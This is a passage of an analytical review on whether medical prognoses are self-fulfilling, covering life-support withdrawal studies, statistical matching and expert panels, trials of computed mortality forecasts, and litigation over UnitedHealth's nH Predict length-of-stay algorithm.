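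Combining signs also helped predict outcomes. By day 7, 15 patients had two or more bad signs, and 14 of them did badly. The other patient, who recovered, had no reflexes and a highly malignant EEG, but the N20 wave was present and the NSE level was below the cut-off. All the bad signs had gone by the second week. By day 14, 16 patients had two or more bad signs, and none of them recovered. A single bad sign was much weaker evidence, at least early on. Of the 18 patients with exactly one on day 7, 5 recovered, compared with 1 of the 16 who had exactly one on day 14.

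Patients' behavior also helped predict recovery, provided that doctors waited. The Coma Recovery Scale–Revised runs from 0 to 23 and rates responses such as following an object or obeying a command. The median first score was 1 both in patients who later recovered and in those who did not, but the median best score within 14 days was 17 in patients who recovered and 4 in the others. The best score within 7 days added no predictive value to the other tests, whereas the best score within 14 days raised the AUC of a prediction model from 0.888 to 0.925. Still, 9% of the patients who recovered had a best score of 3 or less, the cut-off for predicting that a patient would not recover. The researchers chose that cut-off using the same patients, so it will probably be somewhat less accurate elsewhere.

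Avoiding errors meant that the tests were often inconclusive. Two bad signs identified fewer than a quarter of the German patients who did badly, compared with 49% in Italy and 58% in Korea. The German researchers didn't use brain scans, had few usable evoked potentials and used a higher threshold for NSE. They had also left out the patients with the worst test results, because doctors had already withdrawn their treatment.

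### How far to trust the zeros

The German study had 39 such patients, about a quarter of those who otherwise qualified. If only two of them had two bad signs but would have recovered with continued treatment, the false-positive rate for two signs at day 14 would have been about 6% instead of zero.

Goetze and colleagues checked whether this had happened by comparing the 39 with the patients who stayed on treatment. The two groups looked alike on admission, but over the next two weeks the 39 had worse results than even the continued-treatment patients who had poor outcomes. Their median NSE level was 81.6, compared with 29.6 in the patients with poor outcomes and 20.3 in those who recovered. Complete data were available for 30 of the 39, and a model built from the other patients gave 27 of them at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. The remaining three had serious illnesses besides the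 brain injury, which may explain why their treatment ended. Goetze and colleagues conclude that doctors were probably not withdrawing treatment from people who could have recovered.

This check would detect doctors who withdrew treatment from patients with good test results, but it is much less able to detect patients with misleading bad results, who are the ones that matter for self-fulfilment. The doctors knew the results, so the patients whose treatment they withdrew would have had bad ones whether the tests were right or wrong. The model was also trained on a group in which some of these signs were rare. The N20 wave was absent in 48% of the patients who had treatment withdrawn, but in only 3 of the 61 others with a usable test, and the model did not include it. The 39 patients' low scores on the recovery scale are also unsurprising, since half of those with a known date of death had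 died by day 11 and had less time to improve.

The Korean and Italian studies avoid most of this problem because so few patients were missing. But in both, as in the German study, the treating teams could see the test results. Doctors can reduce care without formally withdrawing it, for example by treating a later infection less aggressively. In the Italian study, patients who were still unconscious a week or more after sedation ended went to a long-term care unit if they had no N20 wave and to a rehabilitation unit otherwise. If rehabilitation helps some of these patients, the N20 result partly caused the outcomes it predicted. The German study did not systematically record causes of death or later limits on treatment, and most of the deaths came after intensive care. These influences are probably much weaker than switching off a ventilator, but none of the three studies measured them.

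Even if none of this happened, the small samples leave the true rates uncertain. There were no false positives among the 20 recovered German patients who had an EEG within 14 days, but the true false-positive rate could be as high as 17%. If none of 16 patients with two bad signs recovered, the true chance of recovery for such patients could still be as high as 21%. In the larger studies, none of the roughly 320 patients flagged in Korea or the 80 flagged in Italy recovered well either. If all these patients were alike, the upper limit on their chance of a good recovery would be about 1%. They were not quite alike, because the studies used different tests at different times, but the agreement between the studies is hard to explain by chance or by early withdrawal.

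The ICH Score was much less accurate than the cardiac arrest tests, even in its most confident predictions. Of the 13 people with 4 points in the study by Morgenstern and colleagues, two could walk unaided three months later. The score uses a few facts available on arrival, while the cardiac arrest tests start at least a day later for the EEG and three days later for the reflexes, and can give conflicting results. The score predicts death within a month, whereas a poor prognosis from the cardiac arrest tests also counts as correct if the patient survives with severe disability. After 90 days, 27% of the brain haemorrhage patients had died, but 70% had a poor outcome by the German study's definition.

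The reassuring results apply only to patients with two or more bad signs. Among the 53 German patients who had no bad signs on day 7, 29 did badly and 24 recovered, so the absence of bad signs did not reliably predict recovery.

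## Estimating what would have happened to patients who died after withdrawal

In the German study, 39 patients died after withdrawal, and how they would have fared with continued treatment could only be guessed. The uncertainty is much larger in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, which covers 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre. Of these, 620 (26%) left hospital conscious and 1,431 died in circumstances that leave their prospects unknown. With full treatment for everyone, the recovery rate would have been between 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have.

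That range is too wide for doctors or families to use. Researchers have tried to narrow it by finding similar patients who stayed on treatment, fitting statistical models to data from such patients, and asking experts to review each death.

### Matching

Matching has three steps:

1. Researchers build a model that estimates each patient's probability of having life support withdrawn, called a propensity score, from features such as age and severity of injury.
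2. They pair each patient who died after withdrawal with a patient who had about the same probability but stayed on treatment.
3. They take the outcomes of the patients who stayed on treatment as an estimate of what would have happened to the others.

*Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders, 2024) applied this method to people with brain injuries in intensive care at 18 American trauma centres. The study included 1,392 patients, and its model of withdrawal used demographic and socioeconomic features, according to *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Ninety of the patients died after withdrawal, more than 30% of them within three days of the injury. Sanders found matches for 80 of the 90.

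Of the 56 matched patients followed to six months, 31 had died. More than 30% of the 25 survivors, meaning at least 8 people or 14% of the 56, had regained at least partial independence at home. Prospects were better where withdrawal had been less likely. When the modeled probability of withdrawal was 27% or less, at least half of the survivors were partly independent by six months. When it was between 27% and 70%, nobody reached that level until a year after the injury. The method cannot estimate the prospects of the patients without a match, who were the oldest and most severely injured, because nobody like them stayed on treatment.

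*Pitt study underscores chance for independence after severe brain injury* (Troy, 2026) reports that Shawn Eagle and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh followed patients for two years, using the records of more than 500 people with severe brain injuries whom one hospital treated between 2002 and 2018. Of the patients who still needed round-the-clock help after three months, about 38% became partly independent within two years. Some took more than a year.

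A press release from UPMC, the hospital system where the study took place, made the stronger claim that more than one in three critically ill patients could have become partly independent if their treatment had continued. If that claim is based on the 38%, it is too high, because the 38% leaves out everyone who died in the first three months. If 55% of such patients die, as in Sanders's matched group, 38% of the remaining 45% is about 17% of all patients, plus any who regained independence before three months.

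In UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), Eagle says that patients who go on to recover well often don't follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, whereas doctors often withdraw life support within three days. UPMC's doctors have traditionally waited longer, so some of their patients may have already failed to improve before life support was withdrawn. A comparison based on the original injury would miss this.

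### Early and late withdrawal after cardiac arrest

Guidelines advise doctors to wait at least three days after a cardiac arrest before withdrawing life support on neurological grounds, because no test is reliable enough before then, but many doctors don't wait. ROC PRIMED, a North American trial of resuscitation methods, included 4,265 patients who survived for at least an hour in hospital. Doctors withdrew life support from 919 of them within about three days because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and all of them died. Of 916 matched patients, 25% left hospital alive and 16% left in good functional condition.

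If the same rates hold across the United States, about 9,200 patients a year have life support withdrawn this early. About 2,300 of them would otherwise have left hospital alive, nearly 1,500 in good condition. *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common* reports similar figures for 24 hospitals. Among patients matched to the 459 who had treatment withdrawn early, 21% had a good outcome, and a model predicted a good outcome for 19% of the 459.

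A serious weakness of these comparisons is that the trial data lacked details of patients' neurological condition, so the matched patients may have had milder brain injuries. Some may even have been awake on arrival, as were 764 of the 3,707 patients at the American centre with the 1,431 unexplained deaths. Such differences would make the estimate of avoidable deaths too high. But the matched patients also included people whose life support doctors withdrew after the third day, which would make the estimate too low.

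Lagebrant and colleagues studied later withdrawals, using data on 497 patients from two international trials. Doctors had withdrawn life support from these patients on neurological grounds, typically about six days after the arrest. The researchers matched as many of them as they could with patients from the Korean and Italian groups in which doctors rarely withdrew life support. Only one of the matched patients who had treatment withdrawn recovered well, compared with 18% of the matched Korean patients and 26% of the matched Italian patients. After reweighting the Korean and Italian groups to resemble all 497 patients, the researchers estimated that 17% to 18% of the 497 would have recovered well with continued treatment.

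That average combines two very different groups. Of the 497 patients, 303 had at least two of the bad signs in the European guidelines, and none of the patients matched to them recovered well. The estimated 85 to 88 patients who would have recovered well must therefore all be among the other 194, which gives that group about a 45% chance of a good recovery. Lagebrant and colleagues describe "up to 18%" as the figure for patients without two bad signs, but their table gives it for all 497.

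The 45% is probably too high because the matching accounted for the number of bad signs but not for whether the patient was still unconscious. Of the 975 Korean patients available for matching, 339 recovered well. Youn and colleagues used the same registry and found only 108 good recoveries among patients who were still unconscious and unsedated on the fourth day. Many of the others had probably woken by then, and no doctor would have considered withdrawing their life support. In Youn and colleagues' study, about 32% of patients with fewer than two bad signs recovered. Applying that rate to the 194 gives about 62 missing recoveries, or 12% of the 497. Even this could be too high, since the Korean patients were on average ten years younger.

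### When matching gives the wrong answer

In *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Healy, Edlow and Bodien tested such methods on simulated patients, whose outcomes under continued treatment they knew. They generated 10,000 groups of 500 patients with head injuries, 27.5% of whom would have had a good outcome if everyone had stayed on treatment. They then simulated withdrawing treatment from some patients and tried to recover the 27.5% figure in three ways. First, they left out the patients who had treatment withdrawn. Second, they counted all of those patients as poor outcomes. Third, they used weighting, a method closely related to matching, which counts patients who stayed on treatment more heavily the more they resemble those who had it withdrawn.

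| What determined withdrawal in the simulation | Estimate if these patients are left out | Estimate if all count as poor outcomes | Estimate from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 27.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Six recorded features, such as age and injury severity | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| The same six features and one unrecorded feature | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Certain knowledge that the patient would do badly | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |

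Weighting works well when the researchers have recorded whatever influenced the decision. It fails in the last row, where doctors withdraw life support only from patients who would have done badly anyway. In that simulation, about a quarter of patients have treatment withdrawn, so an estimate of 34.8% implies that roughly 29% of those patients would have recovered, when in fact none would have. A matched estimate of 16% or 20% therefore does not by itself prove that anyone died unnecessarily.

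Real doctors don't know for certain who would recover, especially in the first three days. In the 24-hospital comparison, patients in the United States were more likely to have life support withdrawn early even after adjustment for age, shock and the length of the arrest, and the country where patients are treated doesn't indicate how badly their brains are damaged. Healy and colleagues think the third row is closest to reality. In that row, weighting is off by less than one percentage point, but the researchers chose how strongly the unrecorded feature affected recovery. The error would be larger if doctors notice something that predicts recovery much better than age or injury severity does.

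### Models fitted to fully treated patients

A model can replace the matched pairs. Researchers fit it to patients who received full treatment, then use it to predict how patients whose treatment was withdrawn would have fared with full treatment. Weimer, Nowacki and Frontera (2016), in *Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy in Patients With Intracranial Hemorrhage*, did this for 383 people with bleeding in or around the brain. Their result is the main evidence against the possibility that many patients who died after withdrawal would otherwise have recovered.

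Doctors had withdrawn life support from 26 of the patients. According to the models, with full treatment these patients would have had a median 35% chance of dying in hospital, but a median 98% chance of being dead or severely disabled a year later. Weimer and colleagues conclude that withdrawal may have hastened some deaths, but that nearly all of these patients would have had a poor outcome anyway. Withdrawal therefore made many of the doctors' forecasts come true if they were forecasting death in hospital, but made little difference if they were forecasting death or severe disability within a year.

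The evidence is thin, however. To check their models, the researchers used 20 similar patients who had stayed on treatment. The models gave 16 of them at least an 80% risk of death or severe disability, in line with what happened, but these patients came from the same group that the models were built on. The unit also withdrew life support from only 7% of its patients. A unit that reserves withdrawal for the most hopeless cases should make few mistakes, but that isn't evidence that hospitals that withdraw treatment much more often also make few.

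Another study of brain haemorrhage reached almost the opposite conclusion, largely because it defined a good outcome differently. Cardiovascular Business' *ISC* (2013) describes how David Tirschwell and colleagues in Seattle matched 78 patients who had life support withdrawn with 78 who did not. They graded disability at discharge from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death) and counted 4 or lower as "acceptable", although patients who score 4 need help with everyday activities.

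| Definition of a good outcome at discharge | Life support continued | Life support withdrawn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 3 or better | 6% | 1% | 5 points |
| Score of 4 or better | 38% | 4% | 35 points |
| Alive | 63% | 10% | 53 points |

Data from the same 156 patients can therefore support a claim that withdrawal deprived 5 in 100 of them of a good outcome, or 35 in 100. Tirschwell and colleagues emphasised the larger figure and acknowledged that many people would not find such an outcome acceptable. But discharge is also early to judge a patient's outcome. Many haemorrhage patients in Morgenstern and colleagues' study were still improving after a month, so some patients with a score of 4 at discharge would probably have improved too.

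How a model treats deaths after withdrawal also affects its forecasts for later patients. Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023) built two kinds of model from the records of comatose patients in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*. One counted patients who died after withdrawal as having failed to wake. The other predicted the time to awakening, using each patient's record only up to withdrawal and treating what would have happened later as unknown. The first gave systematically more pessimistic predictions for patients at higher risk of withdrawal. The second ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.93 at the original hospital and 0.83 at another.

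This is good evidence that the usual way of recording these deaths makes forecasts more pessimistic, but it doesn't establish which forecasts are right. The second model ends follow-up when treatment is withdrawn, which assumes that these patients had the same prospects as similar patients who were still on treatment that day. If doctors correctly identified the patients with the worst prospects, the second model is too optimistic.

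### What experts thought of 1,431 deaths

Expert reviewers can use details that no statistical model contains. For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 38 specialists from several countries spent more than 1,000 hours reviewing the 1,431 deaths. On video calls, a presenter described each case to three or more experts and showed them the original brain scans and EEGs. After asking questions, each expert independently estimated the probability that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if life support had continued. They used a seven-point scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

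The best-known result is that at least one expert estimated a chance of 1% or more in 63.8% of the cases. The figure drops quickly if the threshold is raised or all the experts have to agree.

| Chance of recovery with continued treatment | At least one expert thought so | All the experts thought so |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| At least 5% | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
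| At least 10% | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The researchers chose 1% because doctors and others involved in such care had told them in earlier work that it mattered. A family might well want to know about a 1% chance. But 913 patients with a chance of recovery are not 913 avoidable deaths, since if 100 patients each had a 1% chance, one would recover on average. The total also depends on the size of the panel, because a case counts if even one expert gives the patient that chance. If a fifth of all experts would give a patient at least a 1% chance, a panel of three would include at least one of them 49% of the time, and a panel of ten would 89% of the time.

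The table allows a rough estimate of how many patients would have recovered. If the most optimistic expert was right about every patient, the bottom of each range gives about 37 recoveries, and the top gives about 100, assuming an average of 25% for patients with a chance of at least 10%. If the most pessimistic expert was always right, the same method gives between 6 and 30. So the experts' answers imply that between 6 and 100 of the 1,431 patients would have recovered, or at most about 7%.

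Of the 1,431 patients who died, 867 did so after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because an unrecorded decision to hold back treatment might have contributed. Even if every missed recovery was among the 867, the most optimistic experts' estimates imply a recovery rate of only 4% to 12% in that group. The experts also used a generous definition of recovery, which counted patients who would have left hospital conscious but dependent on others. The researchers justify this definition by pointing out that most patients continue to improve after discharge.

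Experts may share the pessimism that the exercise was meant to detect. They knew that each patient had died, and most had trained in hospitals where deaths after withdrawal seemed to confirm forecasts of a poor outcome. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders. This may reflect local pessimism, although the outsiders may have been less sure about an unfamiliar hospital. The estimates could instead be too high, because five of the seven points on the scale were for chances above 1%, and some experts may have felt they should use the whole scale.

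The researchers tested their experts by slipping in the records of 30 patients who had recovered. The experts did well, usually rating recovery as more likely than not and never giving it less than a 25% chance. But they saw each survivor's records up to discharge, whereas half of the neurological withdrawals took place within 76 hours of the arrest. Recognising a recovery from a complete hospital record is much easier than recognising the potential for one in a patient who died on the third day, and nobody can check the experts' estimates for the patients who died.

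### How large the hidden harm could be

Some doctors believe that many patients die because their doctors are too pessimistic. John Kanter, a neurosurgeon at UPMC, says that survival after a severe brain injury can depend on "who is on call", and that giving patients more time lets a meaningful number regain some independence. The matched comparisons support him if the recorded features capture nearly everything that affects recovery, and if the patients would have accepted partial independence, perhaps after two years of care. Eagle and colleagues note that only a minority of survivors recover to this level and that a family may be unable to support the wait.

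Others think that careful doctors rarely withdraw life support from anyone who would have done well. Besides Weimer and colleagues, they can cite Doerrfuss and colleagues, whose hospital usually observed patients for at least seven days and combined several tests. Some of its patients stayed on life support despite poor findings, and none made an unexpected late recovery. People who hold this view assume that doctors' unrecorded impressions are mostly right, and they count severe disability as a poor outcome.

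The two sides disagree less once they specify which withdrawals they mean. There is little evidence that patients with two bad signs on properly timed tests would have recovered well if treatment had continued. The high estimates of missed recoveries come from withdrawals in the first three days and from patients whose test results were inconclusive. Larger studies of the same kind won't settle the dispute about these patients. A matched comparison of 100,000 patients would still miss whatever the doctors saw and didn't write down, and so would a model fitted to the same records. Even a thousand experts could all be too pessimistic if they trained in the same hospitals.

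Estimates of how many cardiac arrest patients would have recovered if life support had not been withdrawn for neurological reasons range from about 1%, according to the most pessimistic experts, to about 20%, based on matched comparisons. With roughly 9,200 early withdrawals a year in the United States, that is about 90 to 1,800 people a year. The extremes are the least convincing parts of this range, because the experts behind the low estimate rarely saw their forecasts tested and the comparison patients behind the high one were probably less badly injured. A rate of 5% to 12% would fit both the more optimistic experts' estimates and the outcomes of Korean patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day, although these two sources use different definitions of recovery. For head injuries, the matched estimate of at least 14% is based on about eight people who regained some independence.

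## Trials and deployments of computed forecasts

Most of the forecasts behind those deaths were doctors' own judgements, which nobody can withhold from the doctors to see how the same patients would have fared without them. Computed forecasts are easier to study because a hospital can show them to some doctors and not to others, then compare what the doctors do. This also avoids the ethical objection to randomising patients to withdrawal, because doctors and families still choose the treatment.

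The trials mostly tested whether computed forecasts change decisions, which is only the first step towards self-fulfilment. Their results ranged from almost no effect to a fourfold change.

### Survival estimates that changed almost nothing

SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, took place at five American teaching hospitals. Its organisers wanted fewer patients to die slowly, in pain and on machines. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) describes a first phase that observed 4,301 patients with life-threatening illnesses. Of those who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, and 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders came within two days of death. *The SUPPORT Prognostic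 Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) presents a model, built with data from the same patients, that estimated survival over 180 days.

The trial covered another 4,804 patients. The researchers randomly assigned groups of doctors, by specialty, to carry on as usual or to receive the computed forecasts. The forecasts gave a patient's chance of surviving to each day of the next six months, the likely result of resuscitation and the risk of disability after two months. In the forecast group, a specially trained nurse also talked repeatedly with the patient, the family and the doctor about prognosis, pain and the patient's wishes.

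Care hardly changed. In the control group, 37% of patients discussed resuscitation with their doctor, compared with 40% in the group with forecasts. Connors and colleagues report the other results as adjusted ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.02 for the incidence or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15) and 0.97 for days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death (0.87 to 1.07). Patients' pain did not improve, and hospitals used no fewer resources. Doctors may have become somewhat better at knowing which patients wanted to avoid resuscitation (ratio 1.22, 0.99 to 1.49).

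These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average effect on treatment, but effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If doctors stopped treatment sooner for patients with a 10% chance of survival and persisted longer for those with a 90% chance, the total number of days in intensive care might not have changed.

Critics offered many reasons for the failure. In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) considered ten of them, including that doctors could too easily ignore the nurses, that the forecasts were hard to take in, and that the help came too late in a patient's illness. They judged each one inadequate to explain the result. Several of these researchers had worked on SUPPORT, so they were not neutral. A combination of small problems could also still have caused the failure.

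*Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*, the protocol for a later study, mentions another hypothesis, that SUPPORT gave doctors information without changing the system they worked in. In most intensive care units, aggressive treatment is the default when people are unsure, and it often continues without anyone reconsidering it. If a doctor reads a gloomy forecast and does nothing, the treatment continues. This is a plausible explanation of why a forecast might have no effect, but SUPPORT did not test it.

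SUPPORT found no clear sign that its forecasts influenced treatment, so it gives no evidence of self-fulfilment. The forecasts also probably did little to distort their own measured accuracy. But the survival model could reflect earlier self-fulfilling prognoses, because it was built on data from patients whose doctors were already deciding when to stop treatment.

### Forecasts with a reminder attached

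Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested computed mortality forecasts in nine cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania Health System, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. Along with the forecasts, clinicians received suggestions and reminders to hold "serious illness conversations", in which patients talk about their prognosis and what they want from treatment. Oncologists often put these conversations off, partly because they identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months.

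Every Thursday, a model estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Clinicians then received:

- an email with the number of conversations they had held in the past four weeks and a comparison with their colleagues
- a list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risks, leaving out anyone below 10%
- a text message on the morning of each listed patient's appointment, unless the clinician had opted out or somebody had held a conversation in the previous two months

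All the clinics began without the system. Every four weeks, two more groups of clinics, chosen in random order, started using it. Until a clinic started, the model ran without showing clinicians its predictions, so the researchers knew which patients it would have flagged. The share of appointments with high-risk patients that led to a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%.

Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the trial to 40 weeks and 20,506 patients and also looked at how patients died (*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*).

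| Outcome | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments with a conversation, high-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Appointments with a conversation, other patients | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Hospice care before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |

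The effect on conversations is convincing, although clinicians still recorded no conversation at about 86% of appointments with high-risk patients. The effect on cancer drugs is much less certain. Only 24 patients in the control group received them in their last two weeks of life. The odds of receiving them fell by about 30% in the unadjusted figures but by 75% after adjustment for clinic and period, and a result that depends so heavily on adjustment needs confirmation. Every clinic had the system from week 17, so the comparison also relies on separating the system's effect from other changes over time, including the start of the Covid pandemic in the trial's last weeks.

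It is also unclear how much of the change was due to the forecasts. Conversations became more common even with patients whom the model had not flagged. After adjustment, the odds of a conversation rose by a factor of 2.6 for high-risk patients and 2.1 for the others. Clinicians may have got used to thinking about mortality, or the weekly comparison with colleagues may have led them to hold more conversations with everybody. They had already been getting weekly performance emails for a year before the trial, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, but the new emails had different messages. No clinic received the forecasts without the reminders, or the reminders without the forecasts. The 2020 report suggests that the opt-out default may have mattered most, but the trial could not test this.

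### Why a prompt has more effect than a number

A prompt is likely to have a stronger effect than a forecast alone. SUPPORT gave doctors probabilities and left them to work out what to do. The Pennsylvania system described the listed patients as people "who may benefit from" a conversation, so a clinician did not have to decide whether a 34% risk of death was high enough to act on. It also sent the reminder automatically on the morning of the appointment, when the clinician could act on it. Clinicians had to make an effort to avoid the reminder, rather than to use the forecast as in SUPPORT.

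The two studies are not a clean test of this because they differed in almost everything else. Their results are also more similar than their headlines suggest. The reminders' clear effect was on conversations, which take much less commitment than stopping treatment. Neither study found a difference in the use of intensive care, though the Pennsylvania estimate was too imprecise to exclude a substantial one.

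The Pennsylvania trial shows that the forecasts influenced care, but not that they were self-fulfilling. A conversation might lead a patient to give up chemotherapy and die sooner, which would help the forecast come true, but it might also spare a frail patient a toxic treatment and prolong their life. Neither report compares survival with and without the system. The silent forecasts would allow that comparison, since the researchers could count deaths among patients flagged before and after each clinic started using the system.

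Written cases would be a cheaper way to separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the prompt that comes with it. Researchers could give many doctors the same case, show a computed risk to a random half of them, and add a recommendation for a random half of that group. In *Results from the national sepsis practice survey*, O'Brien, Aberegg and colleagues (2009) sent American intensive care specialists descriptions of a patient with septic shock and several failing organs. The cases all had the same score on APACHE II, a standard measure of severity, and the doctors predicted the outcome and recommended whether to limit care. But the predictions were the doctors' own. A doctor who predicts death and recommends limiting care may be acting on the prediction, or may have become pessimistic about survival because continued treatment seemed wrong. Only randomly assigning the forecast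 could distinguish these explanations.

### A forecast that became a target

Doctors in the Pennsylvania clinics could ignore the reminder and carry on with the appointment. An American insurer tied a forecast to a much stronger default, which was to stop paying for a patient's care.

nH Predict, a tool owned by naviHealth, forecasts how long older people will need to stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The insurer UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. Staff enter details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical ability, and the software compares the patient with others in a database of 6 million. The patients being assessed belong to Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the public insurance that covers most Americans over 65. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital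 stay, so an insurer can save a lot of money by ending stays earlier.

A 2023 investigation of the tool by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, is reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They obtained internal documents that set performance goals for naviHealth's case managers, who track patients and recommend whether payment should continue. In 2022 the goal was to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it was less than 1%. The goal applied to the combined stays of all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 goal required them to stay less than 101 days in total.

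Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target, whether or not the extra days were justified. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company had fired her partly for missing the target. Case managers could ask for more time, but those interviewed said the company's doctors refused most requests. When a nursing home thought a patient was not ready to leave, a training document suggested asking "Why would this patient be any different?" and explaining that the forecast was based on similar patients across the country.

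UnitedHealth rejects this account. It told STAT that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, that the tool only helps families and care providers plan, and that claims that it gives staff incentives to deny care are false. A spokesperson acknowledged the 1% target but said that it used company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to individual patients. The documents are the strongest part of STAT's evidence. The claims about how managers enforced the target come from a few former employees, at least one of whom had lost her job, although the interviews and internal messages from 2021 describe similar pressure.

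### What the target does to the record

Suppose 50 patients are forecast to stay an average of 17 days but need an average of 22. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and most families can't afford to continue, the recorded average will be close to 17 and the forecast will look very accurate. The record will show when patients left, but not whether they were ready to leave. Forecasts of length of stay are unusually easy to fulfil in this way because the insurer that uses them largely controls when patients leave.

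Even a perfectly unbiased forecast would often miss such a target if nobody acted on it. If individual stays typically vary by about ten days around the forecast, the average for 50 patients will exceed the forecast by more than 1% about 45% of the time by chance. A case manager who met the target month after month would probably be influencing the stays. Chance largely averages out across a whole company, so the target makes more sense as a company-wide goal, which is how the company describes it. But the documents listed it among individual employees' goals. Meeting the target is also weak evidence of accuracy for any one patient, since five stays of 10 days and five of 24 give the same average as ten stays of 17.

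The 2023 target also counted "short stays", which included patients who soon returned to hospital. A patient with a forecast of 17 days who returns to hospital on day 5 takes 12 days off the total, so a bad outcome for the patient can help a case manager reach the target.

Sometimes the forecast conflicted with a patient's needs. An association of nursing homes told a Senate inquiry about a patient who was predicted to be discharged after 13.2 days but had a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine. The insurer did not cover all of those days. In another case, the tool predicted that Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, would need 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying shortly afterwards, when she still could not put weight on the leg or go to the toilet alone. Her daughter kept her in the nursing home for nearly three months, which cost almost $40,000, and a judge later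 ordered full payment.

Patients like Millam resemble coma patients whose families refuse to withdraw life support, because their longer stays show what the forecast missed. They are not a representative sample, because people are more likely to fight a decision when it is clearly wrong and when they have the money and energy to do so.

The "90% error rate" claimed for nH Predict is based only on denials that patients appealed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) traces the figure to a lawsuit against the company, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Whether the other 99,800 denials were wrong is unknown, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%. STAT found no published study that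 compared the tool's forecasts with patients' outcomes. Such a study would need to measure whether patients had recovered, not just when they left care.

There is better evidence that denials increased and care became cheaper. A US Senate report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. In a 2022 paper, executives from naviHealth's parent division reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No* cites a peer-reviewed study that found a 13% reduction in coverage. But naviHealth also brought in case managers, reviewing doctors and performance goals. As in Pennsylvania, nobody has separated the forecast's effect from the effects of these other changes.

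If STAT's account is right, nH Predict is the clearest example of a self-fulfilling forecast among these cases, at least for length of stay. It is not evidence that forecasts of poor recovery cause poor recovery. Some patients did badly after going home, including a man who was back in hospital with bacterial meningitis within a day, but we can't tell from individual stories how often earlier discharge was to blame.

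### The lawsuit in 2026

In November 2023, the families of former patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to Potter, the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. Both depend on whether the company used artificial intelligence for decisions that its insurance documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make, so the families could win without proving that the forecasts were inaccurate.

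In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many internal documents about nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI review board thought of the tool. These documents may reveal a good deal about pressure on staff, but outsiders will probably still be unable to test the model, because the company does not have to provide the underlying data, rules or source code. The order leaves the central dispute, whether the company used the tool to decide coverage, for later.

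UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the main allegations and argues that the case should not become a class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to request class-action status and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may be postponed, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the families another month to name their experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. No court has yet ruled on whether the forecasts determined coverage.

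### When the outcomes become training data

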